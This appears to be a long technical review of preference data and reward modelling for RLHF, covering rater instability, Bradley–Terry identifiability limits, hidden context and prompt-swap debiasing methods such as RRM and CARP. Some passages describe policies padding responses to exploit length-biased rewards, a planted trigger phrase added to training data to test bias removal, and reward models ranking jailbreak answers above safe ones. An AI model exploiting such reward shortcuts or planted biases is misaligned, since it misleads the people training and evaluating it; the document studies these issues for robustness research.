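Giving raters context helps only if they have an opinion about what suits it. In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should check whether raters have such opinions before deciding how to combine their verdicts. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but they are concerned about judgements of qualities such as harm, political neutrality and appropriateness. A measure of contextual appropriateness would depend on these judgements.

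Three ideas from survey research and psychology can help explain raters' answers. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to cooperate. Converse found in 1964 that people who answered the same political questions again months later often seemed to be answering at random. A constructed preference is one formed on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, people choose differently when they hear "90% survival rate" rather than "10% mortality rate", although the two are equivalent. Third, raters may understand the question differently. "Helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each of them may answer with perfect consistency, so asking them again won't expose the problem.

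Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for instability in PRISM's 1–100 ratings and found 44 cases in which the same person had rated an identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. One participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the response "Hi there! How can I help you today?" when the prompt was "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes such as not reading the response, and one as a real but unsettled opinion.

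Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases for being inconsistent, so they show that instability exists but give little idea of how common it is. All 25 non-attitudes involved small talk or factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, where instability would do the most damage. Since PRISM participants often rated several responses to a prompt together, some scores may have changed because the alternatives were better or worse.

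The second dataset is better suited to the question. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), the same 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs that they considered equivalent apart from wording. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One participant gave 100 to one request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. There were only three pairs, and a single researcher judged them equivalent, but a 100-point difference is hard to explain by a change of setting.

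Their most striking finding is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, then divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. They treated raters with a high ratio as inconsistent. They then repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict on whether each prompt scored above 50.

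The appendix gives a smaller number for the filtering alone. Using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11%, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11 prompts. The published 18.6% seems to combine both comparisons, since they total 28 prompts, or about 18.7%.

The ratio is also a doubtful measure of instability, because it never compares two ratings of the same prompt. Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful. A rater who carefully separates mild prompts about self-harm from severe ones can get a high ratio, while one who gives them all 90 gets a low ratio. This might partly explain why the "consistent" raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average. The flipped labels show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the excluded raters lacked real opinions.

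Li and colleagues' analysis suggests that some of the disagreement is systematic. People who had experienced more toxicity online tended to rate prompts as more harmful, and safety models predicted ratings better when adapted to individual raters. But personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which divides disagreement among labellers into its sources, also found in a case study that stable differences between people mattered more than ambiguous items alone.

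*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters remember what they chose. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and they failed to object 91% of the time. One participant had picked a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. The experiment makes raters' stated reasons weak evidence about whether they were judging quality or appropriateness. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, since some explanations still matched the response people had actually picked.

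### Telling missing context from unstable judgement

A single disagreement between two raters doesn't show what caused it. Asking the same rater again helps but isn't enough, because a rater who isn't told the setting might imagine that the response is for a student one day and for a child another. It is most informative to see whether raters repeat their verdicts once the setting is stated.

| Cause of disagreement | Same person asked twice, no setting stated | Same person asked twice, setting stated | Different people, same setting stated |
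| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each person assumes their own fixed setting | Same verdict | Same verdict | Agree |
| People imagine a new setting each time | Verdict changes | Same verdict | Agree |
| Unstable judgement | Verdict changes | Verdict changes | Disagree |
| Different tastes, or different meanings of "helpful" | Same verdict | Same verdict | Disagree |

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a little evidence for the middle column. Its participants compared responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, so they knew who was asking and presumably why. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 74% of cases where their first preference was strong and 59% where it was slight. These numbers are imprecise with only ten people, and a participant's needs may have changed in three days,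 but missing context can hardly explain why about a third of the preferences changed.

Malaviya and colleagues' experiment belongs in the last column, where agreement rose only slightly. Neither study asked the same people to judge the same pair twice with a stated setting and twice without one. Researchers could do this with the two cat explanations, using both the physics forum and the children's tutor as settings. If most people choose the technical explanation for the forum and the simple one for the tutor, and do so again a week later, their earlier disagreement came from missing context. If their verdicts change as often with the setting stated as without it, the problem is unstable judgement, which a more detailed prompt won't fix.

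## Why one preference label cannot separate the two judgements

Even when a rater is careful and has stable opinions, one preference label doesn't show how much of the preference comes from quality and how much from contextual appropriateness. Suppose the rater scores the two explanations of Schrödinger's cat on both and prefers the one with the higher total. If A comes out one point ahead, it might be two points better in quality but one point less appropriate, or one point worse in quality but two points more appropriate. The rater picks A in both cases, and the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the totals.

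To separate quality from appropriateness, a developer needs different kinds of data rather than more labels of the same kind. Examples include ratings on a fixed scale, pairs in which one response has better content and the other is more appropriate, or a record of the setting.

### Adding a constant to every score for a prompt

Take any reward r(x, y) and add a function c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

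r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For two responses to the same prompt, the added term cancels:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on this difference, so every predicted choice and the loss stay the same. A model that scores the two cat explanations 2 and 1 fits the raters' choices exactly as well as one that scores them 102 and 101.

This is why comparisons can't show whether the responses to a prompt are all good or all bad. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, adds that the scores of two responses are comparable only if training comparisons connect them.

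The term c(x) hardly matters for training a policy, because it adds the same amount to the average reward whatever the policy writes. The best policy doesn't change, and best-of-N keeps the same response. But c(x) does matter when developers compare scores across prompts, for example to keep the best 30% of a large pool of responses or to accept everything above a fixed threshold. It also complicates research on whether reward models use the prompt. If a researcher swaps the prompt and a response's score changes, the change may come entirely from c(x).

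### When two causes always occur together

Liu and colleagues prove a different limit. Leaving out random error, they write the probability that a rater prefers y₁ as

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( β_s S + β_a A + α )

Here S is the contextual signal, which measures how much better y₁ fits the prompt than the other response. A measures how much more y₁ has of a context-free feature, such as length. The weights β_s and β_a reflect how much S and A matter to raters, and α is a constant.

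Suppose the better-fitting response in every training pair is also longer, by an amount exactly proportional to how much better it fits, so that S = A in suitable units. Weights of 2 and 0 on S and A then predict the same choices as weights of 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. Their predictions differ only on a new pair where the better-fitting response is shorter.

| Weight on fit | Weight on length | Chance of choosing y₁ in training (S = 1, A = 1) | Chance of choosing y₁ in a new pair (S = 1, A = −1) |
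| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

A policy that pads its responses will produce pairs like the one in the last column.

Liu and colleagues' proof relies on a perfect correlation, and they claim only that the explanations are "not always distinguishable". With a weaker correlation, the data can distinguish them, but this takes more labels. Correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2, for example, have a correlation of 0.94. To estimate the weights of two causes this correlated, an ordinary linear regression would need eight to nine times as many examples as it would for equally precise estimates with uncorrelated causes. Instead of collecting more labels, Liu and colleagues break the correlation by adding responses written for other prompts to the training data.

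The same algebra applies if S is content quality and A is contextual appropriateness, although Liu and colleagues don't use it this way. Suppose a company collects all its labels from one customer-service product, where the more accurate replies also have the more suitable tone. A reward model trained on those labels could learn to reward accuracy, tone or any mixture of the two.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about raters who don't read everything closely. It models the log-odds of a choice as the difference in reward times the rater's attention, plus a default lean towards one option. Whatever rewards and attention levels a researcher assumes, some set of default leans reproduces the observed choices exactly. A larger reward model or more labels of the same kind therefore can't recover the true reward without further assumptions.

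### When the setting is hidden

The physics forum and the children's tutor are examples of hidden context, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define in *Distributional Preference Learning* as information that affects the rater's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity, the criterion in the instructions and even the day of the week can also be hidden context.

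Suppose that 60% of the labels for the two cat explanations come from the forum, where everyone prefers A, and 40% come from the tutor, where everyone prefers B. The prompt is the same in both, so the reward model sees 60 choices of A in every 100. If g is the gap between the two rewards, the average loss is

−0.6 log σ(g) − 0.4 log σ(−g)

The loss is lowest when σ(g) = 0.6, which gives g = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The model therefore scores A 0.41 points above B both on the forum and for the ten-year-old. More labels in the same proportions would only make this estimate more precise.

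Policy training then exaggerates the majority's preference. Under the usual objective, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A rather than B by e^(g/β), which is about 58 when β = 0.1. A policy that initially wrote A and B equally often would write A about 98% of the time in both settings, although 40% of the labels favoured B. Best-of-N would choose A over B every time.

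Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average share of the vote against the others. With more than two responses, this ranking can differ from the majority's preference. If we add a response C, a copy of B with a clumsy opening, forum users prefer A to B and B to C, while the tutor's raters prefer B to C and C to A.

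| Response | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind and 60% still prefer A to B. If raters compare each pair equally often, the fitted reward is about 0.3 points higher for B than for A. Whether the policy learns to write for physicists or for children can therefore depend on which other responses were in the data.

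The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs that appear equally often and a model that can give each response any score. Real reward models are trained on only a few responses to each prompt and generalise from other prompts, so they may not follow the Borda count exactly.

Comparisons also don't record how much each person gains or loses. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its users' preferences. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose one point from reading about it and 20% gain 20 points, mentioning the grant benefits users by 3.2 points on average, but four out of five comparisons go against it.

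Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for mixed groups of users when the developer has no information about who gave each label. However, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses correctly if the hidden context acts like random noise, with the same distribution for every response and independent between responses. The forum and the tutor don't meet this condition, because switching between them changes the values of A and B in opposite directions.

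Developers could also collect labels differently. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that a single Bradley–Terry fit treats differences between users as noise around a shared ranking. The paper distinguishes the number of user–task contexts from the number of repeated comparisons within each. In the cat example, repeated comparisons would help only if the developer recorded whether each came from the forum or the tutor.

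### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a case close to the distinction between quality and appropriateness. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. When a reward model is trained on both halves, its input doesn't include the criterion the rater used.

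They trained one reward model on each half of the data and a third on all of it. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is how often a model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often it agreed with raters about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
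| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the helpfulness accuracy but ranked the harmful answer higher for a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. The harmlessness labels contained enough information to avoid nearly all of these mistakes, but mixing them with the helpfulness labels lost much of that information.

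Siththaranjan and colleagues then predicted a distribution of rewards for each response, much as Zhang and colleagues later did for contested pairs. By their estimate, the text explained 53% of the variation in reward on the combined data, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. The lower figure for the combined data indicated that the preference labels depended on something missing from the text. Ranking responses by a value near the bottom of each distribution cut the jailbreak rate of one version of the model from 32.1% to 13.4% without changing its helpfulness accuracy of 66.2%.

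This is useful when nobody recorded the criterion, and caution is a sensible default for jailbreaks. It would work less well for the two explanations of the cat. Both would have a wide spread of rewards, so a pessimistic ranking might favour a bland third explanation that neither physicists nor children strongly dislike.

### Early tests of whether reward models use the prompt

This algebra doesn't show how much trained reward models use the prompt in practice. They start as pretrained language models, which already represent much of the meaning of text, and they may learn patterns that the labels don't strictly require.

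*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early benchmark called Contrast Instructions, which gave discouraging results. Each item has two similar instructions that need different responses. For example, one asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models and the other for those in additive models. Both responses are good, so a reward model has to use the instruction to choose correctly.

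Shen and colleagues trained reward models from LLaMA-7B on question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. On average, the models scored the right response to an instruction above the other one only 53.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Humans chose correctly 82.8% of the time, but they were three of the researchers, judging 100 examples.

The benchmark also includes the reverse test, in which the response is fixed and the model has to give it a higher score under the instruction it fits. The models got 49.4% and the humans 81.7%. This second result is much weaker evidence of a fault, because the test compares scores across prompts, and Bradley–Terry training does not constrain c(x), the part of the score that depends only on the prompt. A model could therefore choose the right response to every instruction and still do badly on this test.

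In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model from Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF. They then removed more and more of each conversation, starting from the beginning, but left the responses intact.

| Share of the conversation removed | Agreement with raters |
| --- | --- |
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

The model kept about 84% of its advantage over guessing when 90% of the conversation was removed, and more than half when 97% was removed. The responses alone are therefore enough to predict much of what raters will choose.

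However, the deletions started at the beginning, and the user's latest request comes at the end. Dou and colleagues found that the information relevant to judging a response tends to be near the end. The small drop at 90% may therefore mean that the last few lines are usually enough. The raters may not have relied much on the earlier conversation either.

Their other evidence is harder to interpret. They report that the model attends little to the conversation, but their heat map shows that most attention goes to special marker tokens. Depending on the layer, the conversation received 5% to 22% of the attention and the response received 6% to 20%. They also edited a few conversations so that a good response no longer fitted, and its reward stayed high, going from 2.87 to 2.95 in their illustration. But a single response's score can also move with c(x). Comparing the gap between two responses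 before and after the edit would have avoided this problem.

### Poolwise

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studies this free constant by examining how reward scores vary between prompts. The between-prompt share is the fraction of the variation in scores that lies between prompts rather than among the responses to each one. If the average score were the same for every prompt, the share would be about zero.

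On HelpSteer2, the between-prompt share was −0.01 (effectively zero) for human helpfulness ratings and 0.34 to 0.64 for the six main reward models. On the older HelpSteer data, it was 0.26 for human ratings and 0.45 to 0.65 for eighteen reward models and language-model judges. The models therefore rated responses to some prompts as much better than responses to others, to a greater degree than human raters did.

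Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then replaced every prompt with the same fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." If the prompts caused the variation, it should have largely disappeared. The last column of the table shows the correlation, across prompts, between the average score with the real prompt and the average score with the fixed instruction.

| Reward model (HelpSteer2) | Share with the real prompts | Share with one fixed instruction | Correlation of the averages |
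| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| URM-8B | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

The variation remained. Responses to the same prompt share a topic and often a format, and these similarities evidently affect the models even without the prompt. Two closed models used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, behaved similarly.

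The prompt still made a difference. For Tulu-3, the same prompts tended to score highly in both conditions, but for URM and Skywork-Llama the ranking of prompts changed almost completely. The part of the variation that matched human ratings depended on the prompt. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a model's average score for a prompt and the human average was 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts, and −0.03 to 0.15 with the fixed instruction.

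Removing the variation can therefore do harm. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted an estimate of each prompt's average score, the rankings within each prompt stayed the same. But when they used the adjusted scores to select the top 30% of all HelpSteer responses, the average human rating of the selected set fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on the 0–4 scale. The models had learned something useful about c(x), even though Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine it.

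Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested directly whether a reward model can learn the prompt-level information that comparisons leave out. They trained small Qwen3 models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. The training error for each prompt had two parts, the error in the differences between its responses and the distance between their average reward and a target. In one version, the target was the prompt's true average rating. In another, they shuffled the averages among prompts, and in a third they dropped the second part of the error. They trained each version five times and tested it on 1,123 new prompts.

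| Prompt averages in training | Rating of the top 30%, 0.6B model | Rating of the top 30%, 1.7B model | Accuracy within prompts, 0.6B | Accuracy within prompts, 1.7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 3.30 | 3.35 | 73.4% | 75.3% |
| Shuffled | 3.18 | 3.23 | 73.7% | 74.7% |
| Omitted | 3.20 | 3.23 | 74.2% | 76.1% |

Random selection would give an average rating of 2.85. In every matched run, models trained on the correct averages selected higher-rated responses than the others did. Models trained without averages were the most accurate at comparing responses to the same prompt, so a benchmark that measures only this accuracy would have led to the wrong choice of model for this task.

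The gain comes from rating responses on a fixed scale, which shows whether all four responses to a prompt were poor. Those ratings measure helpfulness, so they still don't separate quality from appropriateness. Better selection also didn't clearly lead to a better policy. In a preliminary experiment, policies trained on data filtered using the prompt averages performed about as well as policies trained on data filtered without them.

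### Topic, audience and role

Current reward models can detect when a response belongs to a different prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each HelpSteer2 response under its own prompt and under four random ones. The six main models scored the response highest under the right prompt in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. When the researchers replaced the response with a fixed reply, the right prompt scored highest only about as often as chance, so c(x) alone doesn't explain the result. These models did much better than the LLaMA-7B models did in 2023, although random prompts are easier to reject than the near-identical instructions in Contrast Instructions.

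The models were less sensitive to smaller changes in the prompt. They scored a response higher under its original prompt in 97% to 99% of cases when the replacement was a question from a different domain, but in only 69% to 79% when it was a sub-question of the original. Some of these responses may also have been reasonable answers to the sub-question.

All of these replacements change what the user is asking for. Both explanations of Schrödinger's cat would score badly under a request for a pancake recipe, because neither is about pancakes. Those low scores wouldn't show whether the model scores the simple explanation higher for a child, or whether it scores the same answer differently for a physics tutor and a sarcastic chatbot. A reward model could give low scores to every response paired with an unrelated prompt and still score A 0.41 points above B for the ten-year-old.

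Testing for the effect of audience or role requires keeping the topic fixed. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) uses pairs of examples that have the same prompt and the same two responses. Only the stated context changes, so that the better response in one context is the worse one in the other.

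## Separating the reward by swapping prompts

Changing only the stated context, as Pitis and colleagues do, requires specially written examples. Keeping a response and swapping its prompt for another one from the dataset is much easier. The part of the reward that stays the same after the swap is the prompt-free reward, which depends on the response alone, and the part that changes is the prompt-related reward. Researchers have used such swaps to create training examples and to decide which existing examples to train on. A related approach is to try to recover the prompt from the response.

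### Adding off-topic responses to the training data

Liu and colleagues start from a causal graph, in which arrows show what influences what:

prompt and responses → S → rater's choice

responses → A → rater's choice

As in their proof, S is how well a response fits the prompt, and A is a context-free feature such as length. They want a reward model that behaves as if A had no direct effect on the choice. Changing the prompt could then change which of two fixed responses wins, even though A stays the same. Once S is known, A would not help predict the winner.

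To teach this, they shuffle the dataset twice and give each prompt the responses from two other prompts. Each prompt then has six responses, two of its own and four written for something else. Three rules label the pairs:

- If both responses belong to the prompt, the rater's choice stands.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the label is a tie.

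Suppose raters preferred the technical explanation of Schrödinger's cat (A) to the simple one (B). The shuffles add two pancake recipes, P1 and P2, and two accounts of Pavlov's dogs, D1 and D2. Raters preferred P1 to P2.

| Pair under the prompt "Explain Schrödinger's cat" | Label |
| --- | --- |
| A and B | A wins, as the rater chose |
| A and P1 | A wins |
| B and P1 | B wins |
| P1 and D2 | Tie |

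B beats P1 even though B lost its original comparison and P1 won. Liu and colleagues assume that a losing response is still acceptable for its own prompt, since a language model usually wrote it for that prompt.

Six responses make 15 pairs: the original, eight that mix on-topic and off-topic responses, and six ties between off-topic responses. Across the whole dataset, every response wins four mixed pairs under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. Length, bold type and every other feature that depends only on the response therefore have the same distribution among the winners and losers of these pairs. This holds even for features nobody has thought of, which is the method's main attraction.

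Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This increased the training set from about 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, which implies the model was off by that much on about a third of the pairs it saw. Many of these were probably ties, where any clear preference counts as an error.

### Results for RRM

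The resulting robust reward model (RRM) and an ordinary one both started from Gemma-2-9b-it. RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, so random guessing would score 50%.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Chat Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

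Most of the gain came from Chat Hard, where the ordinary model was close to guessing. Accuracy on reasoning fell by four points.

Liu and colleagues also used both reward models to produce policies, through best-of-N and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reinforcement-learning step. For each DPO prompt, the starting policy generated five responses and the reward model picked the best and the worst. AlpacaEval 2 then measured how often the new policy's responses beat GPT-4's. Its length-controlled version adjusts the win rate for the advantage longer responses tend to have.

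| Policy | Length-controlled win rate, ordinary → RRM | Plain win rate, ordinary → RRM | Average characters, ordinary → RRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 8 | 36.9% → 47.7% | 50.1% → 53.2% | 3,072 → 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | 40.5% → 62.8% | 57.6% → 63.0% | 2,992 → 1,770 |
| DPO | 33.5% → 52.5% | 41.1% → 43.3% | 2,416 → 1,723 |

The plain win rate rose by only two to five points, while responses became 29% to 42% shorter, so RRM mostly removed padding.

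Other comparisons make the method look less distinctive. ODIN, an earlier method that separates only length from the reward, produced a DPO policy that scored 8.39 on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, compared with 8.31 for RRM and 7.27 for the ordinary model. RRM did better than ODIN on AlpacaEval 2, with a length-controlled win rate of 52.5% against 48.3%. Leaving the ties out of RRM changed its results little, giving a win rate of 51.7% and an MT-Bench score of 8.44.

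Liu and colleagues also planted a bias by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the winning responses in the training data, then retrained both models. They then added the same phrase to some of the best-of-N candidates. RRM selected responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. This is good evidence that the method can weaken a bias its designers never describe to the model.

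They also make a stronger theoretical claim, arguing that training on the new pairs removes the arrow from A to the choice altogether, but the pairs don't guarantee this. A reward model could give every off-topic response 0 and every on-topic response 5 plus a bonus for length. It would label all the mixed pairs and ties correctly but still score the longer of two on-topic responses higher, and policy training consists almost entirely of comparisons between on-topic responses. The shorter responses in the table suggest that the real model did not fully learn this rule, but the method doesn't rule it out.

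### How much of a reward gap survives a new prompt

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, used swapped prompts to examine an existing reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B. They calculated the gap in reward between paired responses from two of the model's training datasets, first with the original prompt and then with random ones. The gaps stayed centred on their original values. A model like this would score one explanation of the cat above the other by about the same amount even if the user had asked for a pancake recipe.

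This is compatible with Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's finding that reward models usually score a response highest under its own prompt, because a mismatched prompt can lower the rewards for both responses without changing the gap between them.

Mao and colleagues split the reward into two parts:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

Here r₁ is the prompt-related reward and r₂ is the prompt-free reward. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, they split the gap between two responses in the same way. Write Δr(x) for the full gap under prompt x, and d for its prompt-free part. They choose d so that

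average over prompts of σ( Δr(x) − d ) = 1/2

After subtracting d, the remainder should favour neither response on average across prompts. They derive this condition from information theory. The preferences given by r₁ must share no information with the model's prompt-free preferences, and r₂ must contain no information about the prompt. Many splits could satisfy these requirements, including useless ones in which r₁ always favours the same response by an infinite amount, so they choose the valid split that makes the preferences given by r₁ as varied as possible.

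The left side of the equation falls as d rises, so a binary search can find d by repeatedly halving the range. Suppose the gap between A and B is 3 under the cat prompt, 2 under the pancake prompt and 1 under the Pavlov prompt, and d must lie between −8 and 8.

| Value of d tried | Average of σ(Δr − d) | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | Too high, so search from 0 to 8 |
| 4 | 0.15 | Too low, so search from 0 to 4 |
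| 2 | 0.50 | Stop |

The prompt-free gap is 2, which leaves a prompt-related gap of 1 under the cat prompt. Averaging the rewards would be simpler but less reliable. In an example from Mao and colleagues, a response that scores a million points on one prompt in a thousand has a much higher average reward, even though the other response scores better on all the rest. Because σ never exceeds 1, no single prompt can dominate in this way.

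The result still depends on how much weight each prompt gets. Ideally, the weight would reflect how likely the prompt was to produce both responses, but developers can rarely calculate this for an existing dataset. When they can't, Mao and colleagues give the right prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the others. The example above used equal weights. If the cat prompt had a weight of 80%, the prompt-free gap would be about 2.7 and the prompt-related gap only 0.3. With a weight of 100%, the entire gap would count as prompt-free. The split is therefore partly the researcher's choice. Mao and colleagues accept that simple addition may not suit every reward model, so they don't use r₁ directly as a score.

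### Reordering the training data

Mao and colleagues use the split to decide when to train on each pair. At each step, they calculate how much higher the prompt-free reward is for the winning response than for the losing one. They train on the pair if this gap is small or negative, and put it back for later if the gap is large. The cut-off moves during training, and each pair can go back only a limited number of times.

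The reasoning is that a reward model can already rank the postponed pairs correctly without using the prompt, so more training on them would strengthen that shortcut. Training on pairs where the shortcut fails either weakens it or teaches the model to use the prompt.

They first tried this on a small reward model with a dataset in which the longer response won 80% of the time. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 50.6% with ordinary training and 55.8% with reordering. They then compared full-size models, averaging over three runs:

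| Starting model | Ordinary training | RRM | Reordering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 70% | 75% |

The policies improved too, though the advantage over RRM was less consistent. With DPO, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.5% for ordinary training, 39.5% for RRM and 40.6% for reordering. The difference between the last two is within the variation between runs. With best-of-32, the rates were 35.8%, 41.1% and 44.7%.

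Mao and colleagues think their method does better because RRM trains on mismatched prompts and responses, which could disturb preferences the model learned correctly from the original labels. Their method uses mismatches only for measurement, so every label it trains on comes from the original data. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it.

### Predicting the prompt from the response

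A response that addresses its prompt should contain clues about what the prompt was. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) build a training signal from this idea. Their method, CARP, assumes that each response has two causes, the intention behind the prompt and unrelated choices of style. If several models answer the same prompt, their responses should reflect the same intention but differ in style.

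Lu and colleagues collected 20,000 prompts with one existing response each and had three language models each write one more response per prompt. They ran each response through Llama-3-8B and used a sparse autoencoder to describe the model's internal activity with a small number of active features. They then trained a linear decoder to use each response's features to predict the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. The decoder has to predict the same embedding from all four responses to a prompt, so features of style are of little use.

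The squared error of the prediction, s, measures relevance, and a lower value means a closer match. For the question "Are tacos a Mexican food dish?", the error was 0.7713 for a plain answer and 0.7767 for a gushing rewrite with the same facts.

CARP adds the difference in errors to the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) + k(s_w − s_l) )

Here k sets the strength of the signal, and w and l mark the winning and losing responses. If the reward model scores the winner one point above the loser, the ordinary loss is 0.31. If the winner is also more relevant and the added term is −1, the loss rises to 0.69 and training pushes the rewards further apart. If the winner is less relevant and the term is +1, the loss falls to 0.13 and training pushes them apart less. If the model can give each response any score, the result is the same as training normally and then subtracting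 k·s from the reward.

To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues took 300 pairs of responses about everyday help, mathematics and safety. A language model rewrote each winning response to be longer or more flattering without changing its factual content. The decoder's error was lower for the original than for the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. Training on several responses per prompt helped, since the figure was only 83.3% for a decoder trained on 80,000 prompts with one response each.

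The decoder distinguished winning responses from losing ones with 48.7% accuracy, no better than guessing. Lu and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a signal that reproduced the raters' choices would also reproduce their biases, and an independent signal can add information the labels lack.

The error may instead measure little more than topic. Both responses in a preference pair usually address the prompt, so measuring topic can't show which is better. The mathematics results support this reading. Only a correct solution does what the prompt asks, yet the decoder ranked the winning response higher in just 47% of these pairs. Lu and colleagues warn that the signal may reward responses that are on topic but factually wrong.

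Another of their experiments left out the sparse features. The decoder then chose the winning response in 60% of pairs but recognised the original over its rewrite in only 74.7%. The features therefore filtered out style along with some information that matched the raters' choices, which could have been real quality or just the raters' taste.

The two readings are compatible, because a measure of topic can still offset a reward model's weakness for padding and flattery. The effect on RewardBench suggests that it does:

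| RewardBench category | 2B ordinary | 2B RRM | 2B CARP | 9B ordinary | 9B RRM | 9B CARP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 94.7% |
| Chat Hard | 54.8% | 57.2% | 59.0% | 63.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 83.2% | 68.9% | 79.1% | 89.7% | 81.0% | 88.2% |
| Reasoning | 66.2% | 79.5% | 71.6% | 82.9% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Weighted average | 72.5% | 75.5% | 74.5% | 83.2% | 85.9% | 86.8% |

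The headline improvement, from 83.22% to 86.83%, is for the 9-billion-parameter model. CARP beat RRM by about one point at that size but trailed it by one point at the smaller size. Lu and colleagues chose k by comparing RewardBench results, so the reported gains may be slightly too high. With best-of-8, the length-controlled win rate rose only from 48.3% to 49.9%.

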